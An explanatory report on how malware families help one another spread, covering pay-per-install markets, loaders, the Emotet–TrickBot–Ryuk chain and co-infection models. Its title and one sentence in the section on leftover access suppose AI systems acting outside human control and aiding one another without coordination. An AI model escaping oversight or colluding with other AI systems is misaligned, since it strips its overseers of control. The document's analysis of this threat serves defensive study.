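# How Malware Families Help One Another Spread, and Whether Rogue AI Systems Could Do the Same

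## What it means for one malicious program to help another

Malware, short for malicious software, is any program written to work against the owner of the machine it runs on. Some malware steals passwords, and some sends spam. Ransomware locks a victim's files, usually by encrypting them, so that the criminals behind it can demand payment for the key. Security researchers group malicious programs that share code into malware families and track each family under one name, such as Emotet. The name refers only to the programs, so several gangs may use the same family, and one gang may use several.

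Many criminals leave the job of getting their malware onto machines to somebody else. A loader is a malicious program whose main job is to get onto a machine and install other programs, called payloads. Krebs on Security (2024) explains that "dropper", a word common in news reports, means much the same as "loader". Infected machines receive commands from a command-and-control server, and the set of infected machines that one operator controls remotely is a botnet. The operator can use the machines himself or install another group's program on them for a fee.

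Criminals can also rent or buy malware from its developers, often with support and updates, an arrangement called malware-as-a-service. A criminal who uses such a service, called an affiliate, pays its operators a fee or a share of the proceeds. Microsoft's *StealC and Amadey* (2026) describes two of these services. StealC collects data from browsers, cryptocurrency wallets and messaging applications, and its customers generate their own copies and manage the stolen data through a web page. Amadey is a loader, which customers use to deliver StealC and other malware. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and National Crime Agency describe the same division of labour in *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem* (2023). A different group can carry out each stage of a ransomware attack and sell its work to the next, so investigators often cannot attribute an attack to a single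 group.

In a trade divided like this, one program's success can depend on another's presence. Facilitation occurs when the presence of one program makes it easier for another to spread or survive, whether or not anyone intends it. The operator of the helpful program may earn money from the effect, never notice it, or be worse off because of it.

Ecologists also use the word "facilitation" for species that help one another spread. In 1999, Daniel Simberloff and Betsy Von Holle coined the term "invasional meltdown" for a runaway version, in which introduced species help one another survive in a new place and invaders accumulate faster and faster. Simple facilitation between two invaders is common, but Ricciardi and Simberloff (2025) concede in *Revisiting invasional meltdown* that researchers have rarely demonstrated the runaway version.

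### Three channels

Malicious programs have helped one another through paid delivery, shared suppliers and leftover access. These channels differ mainly in how much contact the parties need.

In paid delivery, one operator pays another to install a payload. This can happen through an impersonal pay-per-install market, where a buyer pays for each machine that receives his program, or through a standing relationship between gangs. Emotet's operators, for example, hired out their infected machines, and Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) lists TrickBot and Ryuk among the operations that benefited. The buyer gets machines without breaking into them, and the seller earns a second income from machines he already controls.

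Groups that never deal with each other may still rent from the same bulletproof host, a provider that ignores or obstructs abuse complaints and police requests, or buy the same crypter, a tool that disguises a malicious program from antivirus software. Any help these customers give each other is indirect, through the fees that keep their shared supplier in business. Microsoft's *Scaling cybercrime disruption through innovation and AI* (2026) reports that separate criminals developed Amadey and StealC but relied on the same infrastructure, and that the people behind such tools "may never interact directly". Sharing a supplier is weak evidence of facilitation, because it shows only that both customers depend on the supplier. Whether they also depend on each other depends on what would happen to the supplier if one of them stopped paying.

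One attacker can help another without contact or consent by leaving access behind. An attacker who breaks into a machine often leaves a back door, a hidden way to get back in. On a hacked web server, this may be a web shell, a script that lets anyone who can reach it run commands there. Stolen passwords can also remain usable after the attack, and if the internet domains that the malware was built to contact expire, anyone can register them. A second attacker who finds one of these does not have to break in, and the first gets nothing in return. Because this kind of help requires no agreement, it is the most relevant to whether AI systems acting outside human control could help one another without coordinating.

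An outside observer cannot always tell whether one group bought access to another's malware or stole it. Microsoft saw Secret Blizzard, a Russian-affiliated hacking group, use Amadey infections to place its own malware on targets in Ukraine. The group could equally well have bought that access from Amadey's operators or customers or stolen it from them.

### Why finding two families together proves little

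When two malware families turn up on the same hacked server, one may have let the other in, or each may have got in separately because the server was poorly secured. Most criminals look for such machines. According to the NCSC, attackers mostly gain their first access by opportunity, for instance by scanning the internet for devices with known flaws, and most ransomware incidents follow from unpatched devices, poor passwords or logins that need only a password. Once a software maker publishes a patch, a working attack on the unpatched version usually circulates on criminal forums in less than a week, and every group that scans for the flaw can then find the same machines.

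A hypothetical example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose 100 of 1,000 machines are weak, and two programs each independently infect half of the weak machines and 1% of the sound ones. About 59 machines carry the first program, and about 25 of those, or 43%, also carry the second. Among the 941 machines without the first program, fewer than 4% carry the second. An analyst with only the infection records would find the second program nearly twelve times as common on machines that carry the first, although neither program affects the other.

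Ecologists have the same difficulty with plants. *Facilitation and Competition among Invasive Plants* explains that when particular invaders keep turning up together, they may be responding to the same conditions, they may have arrived by the same route, or one may actually be helping another. The same three explanations apply to malware. Two families may enter through the same unpatched flaw, one loader may deliver both (in which case each depends on the loader, not on the other family), or one may open the way for the other.

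A recent study suggests that non-native plants often grow together without helping one another. In *Neutral interactions among non‐native plants are common*, He, Yuan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,039 plots in two mountain regions of central China and found several non-native species growing together in 40% of them. They then pooled 4,415 observations from 122 experiments around the world that compared invaders growing with and without other invaders. The interaction was neutral in 70% of cases, the plants competed in 18%, and one helped another in only 12%. The experiments did not take place on the surveyed plots, and the percentages can't be applied to malware, but finding two malicious programs on the same computer likewise does not show that one helped the other.

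A stronger test is to remove the first program and see whether the second declines. *Interacting epidemics and coinfection on contact networks* (Newman and Ferrario, 2013) models a disease that can infect only people who have already had another, so health authorities can control the second disease by reducing the spread of the first. The test also answers an objection that Ricciardi and Simberloff report from their own field, that one species can visibly help another without changing the size of its population. An insect that pollinates a plant does not increase the plant's numbers if pollen was never in short supply. Similarly, a loader may deliver a payload to thousands of machines that the payload's operators could have reached by other means.

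Takedowns, in which police, courts or companies seize or disable criminal servers and domains, come closest to such an experiment. In the 2021 action against Emotet, investigators redirected the infected machines to sinkholes, which are servers that defenders run to receive traffic meant for a malware operator. The operators lost the machines, but the redirection did not repair whatever weakness had exposed each one. A software patch, by contrast, would make a poor experiment because it closes the same hole to both programs, so both would decline even if neither had helped the other.

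A takedown doesn't always show whether one program helped another. If the payload keeps spreading after its loader is taken down, the loader may still have helped, because the payload's operators may have hired a replacement. And if police disable both programs in the same week, researchers can't tell from the decline of one whether it depended on the other.

### A simple measure

A short formula makes the idea more exact. It is this report's own illustration, and its numbers come from no data.

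R = (1 − c)a + cb

R is the average number of new infections that each infection causes. A program spreads if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1. If another program has already compromised a share c of machines, then R = (1 − c)a + cb, where a is the value R would take if every machine were clean and b is the value it would take if every machine were already compromised. Facilitation means that b is greater than a, and competition means that b is smaller.

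A program with a = 0.8 fades away on clean machines, because 100 infections produce 80 more, those produce 64, and so on. If it spreads ten times as well on compromised machines (b = 8) and 5% of machines are compromised, then R = 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 8 = 0.76 + 0.40 = 1.16, so the program spreads. It does so whenever the compromised share c exceeds (1 − a)/(b − a) = 0.2/7.2, or about 2.8%, the point where R equals 1.

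| Share of machines already compromised (c) | R | New infections in the tenth generation, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 11 |
| 2.5% | 0.98 | 82 |
| 5% | 1.16 | 441 |
| 10% | 1.52 | about 6,600 |

The removal test means lowering c and watching R. In this example, reducing the share of compromised machines from 5% to 2.5% is enough to turn growth into decline, so defenders would not have to clean up every machine. If a were 1.1, removing the other program altogether would slow the spread but never stop it. Ecologists call the first kind of help obligate, because the invader cannot spread without it, and the second kind facultative. Newman and Ferrario's model is the extreme case, in which a is zero and a program with b = 8 would spread only if more than 12.5% of machines were already compromised.

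The formula works only if b measures the effect of the other program's presence on otherwise unchanged machines. An estimate of b from the infection records of the 1,000 machines above would be far too high, because it would count the machines' weakness as the first program's help.

The formula also assumes random contact, meaning that an infected machine reaches clean and compromised machines in proportion to their numbers. This assumption fails when a program searches for machines with another program's back door, and it also fails on an ordinary contact network. Newman and Ferrario point out that the people infected by the first disease form a connected cluster, because each caught it from a neighbour. A second disease that travels along the same contacts would meet susceptible people more often than their overall share suggests, so the formula would understate R for malware that spreads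 this way. R does not apply to a payload that arrives only through a loader and never copies itself to another machine. A more useful measure in that case is how many installations the payload would lose without the loader.

The remaining assumption is that c stays constant. It fails after a takedown. It also fails when two programs help each other, because each one's growth prepares more machines for the other. *Fundamental properties of cooperative contagion processes* (Chen and Ghanbarnejad, 2016) studied a model of this loop and found that outbreaks start and end under different conditions, so reversing the change that started one may not stop it. *Outbreaks of coinfections* (2013) adds that such outbreaks can reach full size at once, without the gradual growth that would give warning.

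Results differ on whether mutual help also makes an outbreak easier to start. *Outbreaks of coinfections* found that it can, but an analysis by Cui and colleagues (reviewed in *Coevolution spreading in complex networks*, 2019) put the outbreak threshold exactly where it would be for a single epidemic. The formula gives some reason to expect the second result when both programs start out rare, because c is then close to zero and R is close to a, however large b is. One-way help, which *Secondary invasion* (O'Loughlin and Green, 2017) treats as a separate subject, cannot produce the loop. With one-way help, a program that cannot sustain itself on clean machines lasts only as long as something else keeps c above the level it needs.

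## The pay-per-install market, measured from inside

A payload that never copies itself can still spread if its operator pays someone else to install it. Around 2010, criminals could buy installations by the thousand from pay-per-install services. In *Measuring Pay-per-Install*, Caballero, Grier and colleagues (2011) studied four of these services by posing as infected machines and collecting whatever the services sent.

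### How a sale worked

A client pays a pay-per-install service to put a malicious program, such as one that sends spam, on other people's machines. The client supplies the program and can choose the countries. The service may infect machines itself, but it often buys installations from affiliates, who use their own methods. Some exploit a flaw in the victim's browser, and some hide malware in a file-sharing download. The service pays the affiliates, whereas in malware-as-a-service the affiliates pay the service.

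Each affiliate receives a copy of the service's loader that contains his own identifier. A sale then has four steps:

1. The affiliate gets the loader onto a machine and runs it.
2. The loader contacts the service and downloads the programs of one or more clients.
3. The loader runs those programs and reports back with the affiliate's identifier.
4. The service credits the affiliate for the machine and charges each client for one installation.

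The client does not see how the affiliate got into a machine. The affiliate may already run a botnet and use the service to earn extra money from it, and he can install the loaders of several services on the same machine.

Installations cost $100 to $180 per thousand in the United States and Britain, $20 to $160 in other European countries and less than $10 in most of the rest of the world. The cheapest, mainly in Asia, cost $7 or $8 per thousand, which is less than a cent per machine. Caballero and colleagues took these prices from three sellers' websites, so they are asking prices rather than records of sales.

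Pay-per-install services installed several clients' programs on the same machine. They could not have promised a client exclusive use of it, because they generally could not know what else was already running there. Each additional program made the owner more likely to notice something wrong and clean the machine, and then every client would lose it.

### Posing as infected machines

The researchers took apart the loaders of four services, LoaderAdv, GoldInstall, Virut and Zlob, and wrote programs called milkers that imitated the loaders' network traffic. A milker requested client programs as a real loader would and saved what arrived. It did not run the programs, and the researchers tried to keep it from reporting an installation, so that no affiliate would earn money from the study. A simple milker took about a day to build and test, and one for a service with its own communication protocol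 took two to five days. Zlob's operators banned one of the researchers' computers during testing, but the researchers got around the ban with a new internet address.

Because services sent different programs to different countries, the milkers made most of their requests through Tor, an anonymity network, to appear to be in 15 countries. The Zlob milkers could not reach their service through Tor, so they ran on rented servers in two countries.

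Collection began on August 1, 2010, and Zlob was added in January 2011. By February 2011 the milkers had downloaded 1,060,895 programs, about two-thirds of them from LoaderAdv and most of the rest from GoldInstall. Only 9,153 of the programs were distinct, because the milkers requested downloads often and from many places, and usually received a program they already had.

To identify the programs, the researchers ran each new file in a sealed environment and grouped the files by the network traffic they produced. The 313,791 downloads of August 2010 fell into 57 families, 35 of which the researchers matched to existing names. They included spam programs, fake antivirus products, password stealers and programs that generate false clicks on advertisements. The grouping covered 92% of the August downloads but only 36% of the distinct files, so it describes frequently downloaded programs much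 better than rarer ones.

Clients chose countries to suit their business. Gleishug, a click-fraud program, went only to the United States. Securitysuite, a fake antivirus product, went mainly to Europe and the United States, since its operators needed victims who could read the warnings and pay. Rustock, which sent spam, went everywhere, because a spammer needs little from a machine besides an internet address.

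Clients also kept changing their files to get past antivirus software. On average, a family's operators repackaged their program at least once every 11 days, which changed the file but not what it did. The ten most frequently collected families, excluding those sold as kits, averaged 6.5 days. Securitysuite's file changed more than twice a day, while one unnamed family used the same file all month. Clients usually did this work themselves with tools bought from third parties, while the service repackaged its own loader for the affiliates. Zlob had automated the repackaging, and when the researchers requested one affiliate's loader 27 times in a row, they received 27 different files.

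### How much of the malware trade bought installations

The study's best-known result is that its August collection included 12 of the 20 malware families that FireEye, a security company, had seen most often between April and June 2010. Three of the other eight names were probably generic antivirus labels rather than families, which leaves five families that the milkers clearly missed, including the Conficker worm.

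Twelve out of 20 is a large share for four services, but it does not mean that 12 independent criminal businesses relied on the market. The paper's list classes five of the 12 as downloaders or pay-per-install programs, including Virut, one of the four services studied. A sixth, Zlob, is listed as rogue software but was also one of those services. Some of the malware the milkers collected was therefore the installation trade's own tools. The remaining six, which include Rustock and the password stealer Zbot, are better evidence that ordinary malware operators paid to have their malware installed.

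The researchers also ran a LoaderAdv loader on a laboratory machine and let it install what it received. In less than ten minutes, the machine had Rustock, Zbot, the password stealer Torpig, the spam program Pushdo and loaders from GoldInstall, a competing service. Some of these programs had installed others. Rustock and Zbot were on the same machine because of LoaderAdv, which could still have delivered Rustock if Zbot had disappeared.

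### Buying from one service to sell to another

The client programs that the milkers collected repeatedly included the loaders of other services. Each loader carried an affiliate's identifier, so the researchers could tell which affiliate had bought the installations. LoaderAdv's affiliate 701, for example, used GoldInstall for four days to spread his LoaderAdv loader, so he could sell LoaderAdv the machines he bought from GoldInstall.

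The likely motive was a difference in price. In their conference slides, Caballero and colleagues give the example of Greece, where one service paid affiliates $60 per thousand installations while another charged clients $40. A reseller could buy from the second service, supply the first, and make $20 per thousand without infecting any computers himself.

Some affiliates also bought installations from the service they sold to. LoaderAdv's affiliate 515 spent 20 hours using LoaderAdv to distribute his own LoaderAdv loader in Europe and Brazil. This could be profitable because the service sold the same installation to several clients, so it could charge each client less than it paid an affiliate. The researchers suspected that the service would notice and refuse to pay twice.

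The identifiers show that these purchases took place, but the motives can only be guessed. One GoldInstall affiliate who bought from both services used the name "e4u", and LoaderAdv was trading as Earning4U at the time. The affiliate may have been a reseller profiting from the price difference, or the LoaderAdv gang itself, selling machines to its competitor. In either case, LoaderAdv's affiliates were infecting machines for GoldInstall's clients, whom they had no reason to know about.

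### A price in place of trust

Rustock's operators, who sent spam, and an affiliate who hid loaders in file-sharing downloads had no stake in each other's success. Payment through the pay-per-install service was enough to connect them. Clients had to trust the service because they paid it and could hardly check whether it had sold the same machines to others. Affiliates had to trust it because it paid them only after delivery. But clients and affiliates did not have to trust each other, or any of the other malware families on the machine.

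Payment also lets a program multiply without copying itself. Suppose an infected machine earns the operator 30 cents before its owner cleans it, and the operator spends half of this on new installations. At $100 per thousand installations, each machine funds 1.5 new ones and the botnet grows, but at $180 per thousand it funds only 0.83 and the botnet shrinks. The earnings are invented, but the prices are the lowest and highest that sellers quoted for the United States and Britain.

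Clients may even have helped one another by sharing the cost of an infection. If an affiliate charges $100 for a thousand machines, a single client would have to pay it all, but five clients sharing those machines could pay $20 each. A spammer's fee would then help pay to install a stranger's password stealer. Caballero and colleagues note that a service could charge several clients for an installation while paying the affiliate once. Their data don't show whether services passed the saving on to clients or kept it as profit.

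The milkers also could not see payments. It is reasonable to infer that the clients paid, because the services advertised installations for sale, but some of the programs may have belonged to the services themselves. In August 2010, Virut's loader fetched programs from six web addresses, four of which used a domain with the same registration details as Virut's own command-and-control server. Virut's operators may have been hosting files for clients or distributing their own.

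The download counts do not measure infections. The milkers collected Rustock 61,017 times in August and the Tdss family 4,893 times, but these figures depend on how often the milkers requested downloads and from how many addresses. Three of LoaderAdv's 19 download addresses served only Rustock. The study establishes that the market could carry a family to new machines and that Rustock was on offer every day of the month. It does not show how many machines Rustock gained this way, how many it would have reached by other means, or how much any family needed the market.

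### Rebuilding a botnet at market prices

If installations are cheap, a takedown may achieve little. Caballero and colleagues argued that even if defenders cleaned every machine in a botnet, its operator could return to business with modest payments to one or more services. They inferred this from prices and did not measure how any takedown affected the market.

Prince (2011), in *RSA Conference*, reported an estimate by Joe Stewart of the security company Dell SecureWorks that the Rustock botnet had 250,000 machines in February 2011. At the quoted prices, 250,000 installations would have cost about $1,750 in the cheapest countries and at most $45,000 in the most expensive. The true cost would have been higher, because some machines would have dropped out quickly and had to be replaced. The services also might not have had that many installations to sell.

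One month later, on March 16, 2011, a takedown disabled the roughly 26 servers that controlled the Rustock botnet. Its spam, at least 30% of the world's total according to The Register (2011), stopped. Webroot, a security company, writes on its blog that Rustock sent its last spam that day and that its operators never faced justice.

If Webroot is right, the operators did not rebuild, although they were still free and a service had been distributing their program every day the previous August. Besides new installations, they would have needed new servers and domains, and they had just attracted the attention of Microsoft and the police. Their income had also fallen because one of their main clients, spamit.com, which paid spammers to advertise unlicensed drugs, had closed the previous October. Any of these could explain why they stayed away even though they could afford the installations.

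Caballero and colleagues thought the services would be better targets, because there were far fewer services than malware families and several families shared each one. But they expected new services to replace any that closed, so they recommended identifying and arresting the operators. Closing a service and watching what happened to its clients' programs would also have tested how much those programs depended on it. The Rustock takedown could not test this, because it removed a client and left the services running.

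### The commercial market

A second pay-per-install market operated more openly, with companies as sellers and a dialogue box that asked for the user's consent. Someone downloading a free video player might click "accept" and receive eight other programs too. *Investigating Commercial Pay-Per-Install and the Distribution of Unwanted Software* (Thomas, Elices Crespo and colleagues, 2016), a study from Google, examined this market. The market mostly distributed unwanted programs that stopped short of being malware, such as tools that inserted advertisements into web pages, changed the browser's search engine or charged for fixing imaginary faults.

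The business worked much like the criminal one. Developers paid a network for installations, and the network paid the owners of popular free software or websites to distribute its installer. One of the largest companies reported revenue of $460 million in 2014. Thomas and colleagues also built milkers and ran them every hour against four large networks from January 2015 to January 2016. They collected 446,852 offers for 1,211 products. In a typical week the networks distributed about 160 software families, 59% of which were flagged by at least one antivirus product. Before showing an offer, an installer could check the machine for antivirus software that might flag it, and switch to a different offer if it found any.

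Google's Safe Browsing service, which warns people about harmful downloads, issued more than 60 million warnings a week about software from pay-per-install networks, nearly three times as many as for malware. Thomas and colleagues used these warnings to estimate weekly download attempts, not installations, because a warning may stop a download. The trade still clearly reached many machines, since 14 of the 15 unwanted families that Google most often found installed used commercial pay-per-install.

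Malware operators mostly did not use these networks, despite the amount of software moving through them. *Measuring PUP Prevalence and PUP Distribution through Pay-Per-Install Services* (Kotzias, Bilge and Caballero, also 2016) examined records from 3.9 million Windows machines running Symantec's security software between January 2013 and July 2014. At least 54% of the machines had a potentially unwanted program, or PUP. The researchers looked for 70 well-known malware families and found only 5,586 cases in which a PUP had downloaded one of them. Malware had downloaded PUPs about 11,000 times, or 0.03% of the PUP downloads whose source they could see.

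Both counts are probably too low, because the study covered only those 70 families and relied on antivirus labels to recognise them. But missed labels are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one between a few thousand cases and the 40 million downloads of unwanted programs in the same records. The two trades were similarly structured and could have shared an enormous number of machines, yet they rarely delivered each other's programs.

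Price may be part of the reason, since malware operators could already buy secret installations for much less. A commercial network that delivered malware also risked its reputation with antivirus companies.

| Study | Type of installation | Price per installation | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caballero and colleagues | Secret | $0.007 to $0.18 | Prices on three sellers' websites |
| Thomas and colleagues | With a consent prompt | $0.10 to $1.50 | Rates advertised in 2015 and early 2016 |
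| Kotzias and colleagues | With a consent prompt | $0.01 to $2.00; US average $1.30 | Payments offered to affiliates in June 2016 |

The comparison probably understates the difference. Caballero and colleagues give the prices clients paid, while the commercial rates came from advertisements meant to attract affiliates, who received only part of what the developers paid.

Neither market still exists in the form these studies describe, and their prices are no guide to what criminals pay today. In more recent cases, gangs have paid the operators of large botnets such as Emotet to deliver their malware, or have rented loaders such as Amadey. Customers who rent a loader do more of the work themselves, because they run it and choose what it installs.

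## Emotet, TrickBot and Ryuk, 2018 to 2020

In 2018, security researchers began to find the same three malware families in one ransomware attack after another. Emotet reached a company's computers by email and installed TrickBot, which stole passwords and mapped the company's network. Criminals then used the passwords to spread Ryuk, the ransomware that locked the files. The three families kept appearing together for about two years, which suggests that the people behind them had a closer arrangement than in pay-per-install, where clients generally did not know who had infected the machines they bought.

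### From bank fraud to delivery

Emotet appeared in 2014 as a banking trojan, a program that hides on a computer to steal from its owner's bank account. It targeted customers of German and Austrian banks, and later Swiss ones. *Keeping Up with the Emotets* (Boyarchuk, Mariani and colleagues, 2023) explains that Emotet copied the data travelling between the computer and the bank, whereas most banking trojans of the time altered the bank's web page on the victim's screen. A second version, released later in 2014, could also transfer money out of an account automatically.

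Emotet could install other programs from early on. According to Symantec's *The Evolution of Emotet* (2018), its operators used it in 2014 to load a version of Cridex, another banking trojan. Around 2017 they began to install malware for other groups. Proofpoint's *Threat Actor Profile* traces the change to Emotet's fourth version, first seen in December 2016, which no longer used its own banking component. In 2017 Emotet delivered the banking trojans TrickBot and IcedID and the UmbreCrypt ransomware. It also delivered QakBot, another banking trojan, in a few cases that November and regularly from February 2018.

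Symantec could only guess at the motive, but suggested that bank fraud had become harder because more banks asked customers for a second proof of identity besides a password. Fraud was also laborious. The security company Intel 471 reports in *Understanding the relationship between Emotet, Ryuk and TrickBot* (2020) that before TrickBot's operators turned to ransomware, they needed "money mules", people who receive stolen money and pass it on, and had to keep updating the false content they inserted into banks' web pages. A distributor leaves this work to customers and can also sell access to the same machine twice. Symantec once saw TrickBot and QakBot arrive on a machine within a few minutes of each other.

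Outsiders did not know how Emotet's operators charged for this. Symantec presumed that they took a share of their customers' profits, unlike older pay-per-install services, which charged a fixed price per machine. An operator who takes a share of ransomware profits earns more when a customer reaches a large company than when he reaches a home computer, instead of the same amount for either.

### What IcedID and QakBot gained

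When the IcedID family appeared in 2017, it usually arrived on machines that Emotet had already infected, according to the researchers who discovered it, quoted in Help Net Security's *IcedID*. They took this as a sign that IcedID's operators were not beginners, which assumes that Emotet's operators were selective about their customers.

Emotet helped QakBot get into new networks but could interfere with it once it was there. QakBot could already spread by itself inside a network by guessing passwords to reach other machines. Emotet did the same, so a company infected with both had two programs spreading QakBot at once, and Symantec recorded a jump in QakBot detections in February 2018. But too many wrong guesses can lock an account, and then neither program can use it.

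Symantec saw this conflict as evidence that two groups were involved, since a single group would be unlikely to run two programs that could lock each other out. It also found differences in the programs' code and no overlap between their command-and-control servers. However, both programs used the same packer, a tool that compresses and disguises a program. Symantec thought Emotet's operators packed their customers' malware as part of the delivery service.

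### One infection, stage by stage

The attack began with a phishing email, a message that tricks its reader into opening a harmful link or attachment. Emotet's operators could send millions a day, typically about invoices or payments. In October 2018 they gave Emotet a component that copied up to 180 days of a victim's email, and by April 2019 they were regularly replying to real conversations with a malicious link or attachment, so each infection could make later emails more convincing. The attachment was often a Word document containing a macro, a small program stored in the file. If the reader allowed the macro to run, it downloaded Emotet. The operators then had access to one machine inside an organisation they might know nothing about.

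Emotet then contacted its command-and-control server for instructions. Its module loader could download and run a customer's malware. CrowdStrike's *Big Game Hunting with Ryuk* reports that Emotet's operators chose payloads by country and in 2018 sent TrickBot mainly to victims in Britain, the United States and Canada. This gave TrickBot's operators access to machines in countries where many organisations could afford a large ransom.

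TrickBot collected information an intruder would need to go further into a network. Cybereason's *A One-two Punch of Emotet, TrickBot, & Ryuk Stealing & Ransoming Data* describes a campaign the company had seen on several customers' networks since January 2019. TrickBot tried to disable the antivirus program built into Windows, took passwords from browsers and email programs, and looked for file servers and domain controllers, the servers that manage accounts on a Windows network. In the incidents reviewed in CrowdStrike's *Unraveling the Spiderweb*, TrickBot downloaded more components for this work within hours of starting. One of them looked for signs of financial or payment systems, which could help the attackers decide whether a victim was worth their time.

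People took over at this point. They checked whether the victim belonged to an industry they wanted to attack, and on suitable machines they installed remote-control tools such as Cobalt Strike and Empire. Intel 471 found that Cobalt Strike did not appear to be installed automatically. The intruders then used stolen passwords to move between machines until they controlled a domain controller, which gave them the authority to install a program across the whole network. In CrowdStrike's cases, reaching that point took from a few days to a few months.

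They then copied Ryuk onto the organisation's machines and ran it. CrowdStrike found that they usually did this in a single session of three to eight hours, because defenders were most likely to notice this part of the attack. In Ryuk's first months, CrowdStrike counted 52 ransom payments worth about $3.7 million, an average of roughly $71,000. The smallest known ransom was 1.7 bitcoin and the largest was 99, so the criminals probably set the price according to the victim's size.

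CrowdStrike often could not confirm that an attack had begun with Emotet, because the original email was usually gone from the victim's records by the time investigators arrived. They had much better evidence for the later stages.

### Emotet did not deliver Ryuk

On October 4, 2018, the Onslow Water and Sewer Authority in North Carolina found Emotet on its network. SC Media's *North Carolina water utility ONWASA taken down by ransomware* reports that the utility's staff and an outside security firm responded the same day and believed they had fended off the attack. Nine days later, at 3 a.m. on a Saturday, Ryuk began locking the utility's files. *Hackers hit Onslow County utility with ransomware attack* (Dissent, 2018) reports that officials thought Emotet might have launched Ryuk on a timer. *North Carolina's water and sewer service suffers cyber attack*, from Spain's national cybersecurity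 institute (INCIBE), gives a similar account and describes Ryuk as malware that Emotet downloads.

This simplification became common, but it leaves out TrickBot and the people who used it. The security company Kryptos Logic tracked Emotet throughout 2018 and often saw its module loader install TrickBot and IcedID. Its *North Korean APT(?) and recent Ryuk Ransomware attacks* (2019) concluded that Emotet seldom if ever installed Ryuk directly. Ryuk arrived through a TrickBot infection and other tools. TrickBot did not routinely install it either, because the attackers first explored the network and found a valuable target.

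Kryptos Logic also found that Emotet had been present for weeks before the Ryuk attacks it examined. It listed the water utility among the victims that could have had weeks of warning, so Emotet may have been on the utility's network before the staff noticed it. Kryptos Logic was advertising a service that gives such warnings, but other investigators also found long delays between infection and attack.

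Malwarebytes' *Ryuk ransomware attacks businesses over the holidays* (2019) also infers that a person decided when to use Ryuk, because the company's antivirus software detected it far less often than Emotet or TrickBot. Those counts may understate Ryuk's use, since its operators could disable antivirus software before an attack. Investigators' records from inside the victims' networks are better evidence. Goody, Kennelly and colleagues (2019), in *A Nasty Trick*, likewise describe intruders who deployed Ryuk interactively after TrickBot infections.

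If Emotet had installed Ryuk itself, its operators would have needed an arrangement with Ryuk's operators. In the chain that Kryptos Logic describes, they needed one only with whoever was distributing TrickBot. Emotet's operators could have helped Ryuk's without knowing which of their victims would face a ransom demand.

Emotet was so widespread that some Ryuk victims would have had it even if the two were unconnected. Kryptos Logic had evidence beyond this overlap, because it had watched Emotet install TrickBot and saw that Emotet came weeks before Ryuk. But it claimed only that "some or all" of the organisations in the recently reported attacks had first been infected with Emotet.

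### What TrickBot's campaign tags reveal

Each copy of TrickBot contained a label that researchers call a gtag, short for "group tag". In a tag such as "fred372", Intel 471's made-up example, the letters identify a group and the number probably identifies one of its campaigns. The tag resembled the affiliate identifier in a pay-per-install loader, but Intel 471 thought TrickBot's tags identified customers of the service.

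Over about 18 months, Intel 471 collected 37,000 distinct TrickBot files, which carried about 1,000 different tags but only 59 group names. The company also monitored the servers that controlled various malware families, so it could often work out how the TrickBot files with a given group name had reached victims.

| Group name in the tag | How TrickBot arrived, according to Intel 471 |
|---|---|
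| mor | Emotet, in every sample observed |
| sin, tin, win | IcedID, also known as Bokbot, in every sample observed |
| sat, summ1, trg1 | Ostap, a loader written in JavaScript |
| wmd | Several loaders, including Amadey |
| jim, lib, tot | Probably spam email |

These matches are much better evidence that one program helped another than finding both on the same machine. They also show that TrickBot did not depend on Emotet alone. Five groups (jim, lib, ono, sat and tot) accounted for more than 92% of the files. The files known to have come through Emotet belonged to a different group, "mor", so they made up less than 8% of the total.

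Intel 471 counted distinct files, so that percentage does not measure Emotet's share of TrickBot infections. A group that repackaged TrickBot every day would produce many files even if it infected few machines. Emotet had been delivering TrickBot since 2017, but the "mor" name first appeared in September 2019, so earlier deliveries must have carried other names.

A tag could also identify only the last distributor. Emotet sometimes installed IcedID, which sometimes installed TrickBot. If both happened in one infection, the tag would point to IcedID, and an analyst who relied on it would miss Emotet's role.

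Ryuk could not be traced this way because the gtag was part of TrickBot, and people installed Ryuk by hand after moving through a victim's network. Intel 471 could watch control servers send out TrickBot, but it saw too little of these manual attacks to match Ryuk samples with particular tags. Ryuk also deleted the program that had placed it on a machine, which removed a clue for investigators. Trend Micro reports that the FBI had counted more than 100 organisations attacked with Ryuk since August 2018 and said this deletion was one reason it was hard to tell how the attackers had got in.

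Intel 471 therefore relied on reports from others. Private reports linked Ryuk most often to "mor", and public ones also linked it to "ono". These reports support a connection with Emotet, but they came only from people who chose to share information, so they do not show what proportion of Ryuk attacks began with Emotet. Researchers had already connected TrickBot with Ryuk by January 2019, months before the "mor" name appeared.

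On three dates in early 2020, Intel 471 saw copies of TrickBot with the "mor" tag download Emotet, the reverse of the usual direction. It had found no other example in millions of records going back to August 2018. The company suggested that the people behind "mor" might have direct access to Emotet or some relationship with its operators. Such downloads were far too rare for the two families to keep driving each other's growth, but they are a useful hint about how the operators were connected.

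### The 2023 study of Emotet

Boyarchuk and colleagues, most of them at the software company VMware, wrote a detailed academic study of Emotet. Their own data cover January to June 2022, after police had disabled Emotet and it had returned. The study is therefore most informative about how Emotet worked after its return, and it relies on other researchers' reports for the earlier payloads.

The study began with 47,240 Emotet samples from VMware's customers, which arrived in nine waves of attacks. Researchers ran samples in a sealed environment and recorded which programs each one started, and in what order. They compared these sequences by counting the changes needed to turn one into another. Four sequences accounted for about 80% of the 19,791 samples with a usable record.

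In January 2022 the sequences were unusually varied. The researchers suggested that Emotet's operators may have been trying to evade detection, or that many affiliates may have been spreading Emotet in their own ways. Even with thousands of samples, the researchers could not tell whether one group or many were sending the emails.

They also extracted the addresses of command-and-control servers from about 24,000 copies of Emotet. The 328 addresses belonged to two botnets that had only one address in common. If defenders disabled one botnet, the operators could keep the other running, and they could move infected machines between the two.

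To find out what Emotet installed, the researchers used a modified copy that contacted the servers and collected whatever they sent, much as Caballero and colleagues had done with their milkers. They received eight components, all part of Emotet itself, and did not receive IcedID, QakBot or TrickBot. Some of the components stole email accounts, saved passwords or credit card details, while others sent spam or spread Emotet across a network.

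Even so, Emotet may still have been delivering other groups' malware. The study's timeline, which draws on earlier reports, shows Emotet installing Cobalt Strike from December 2021. Emotet's operators may have reserved payloads for machines that looked valuable, or recognised some of the researchers' requests. The collection system also failed for about two weeks in May 2022. The study does not independently confirm the earlier deliveries, because it relies on other reports when it lists IcedID, TrickBot, QakBot and Ryuk among Emotet's payloads. Including Ryuk is misleading unless the list covers indirect delivery.

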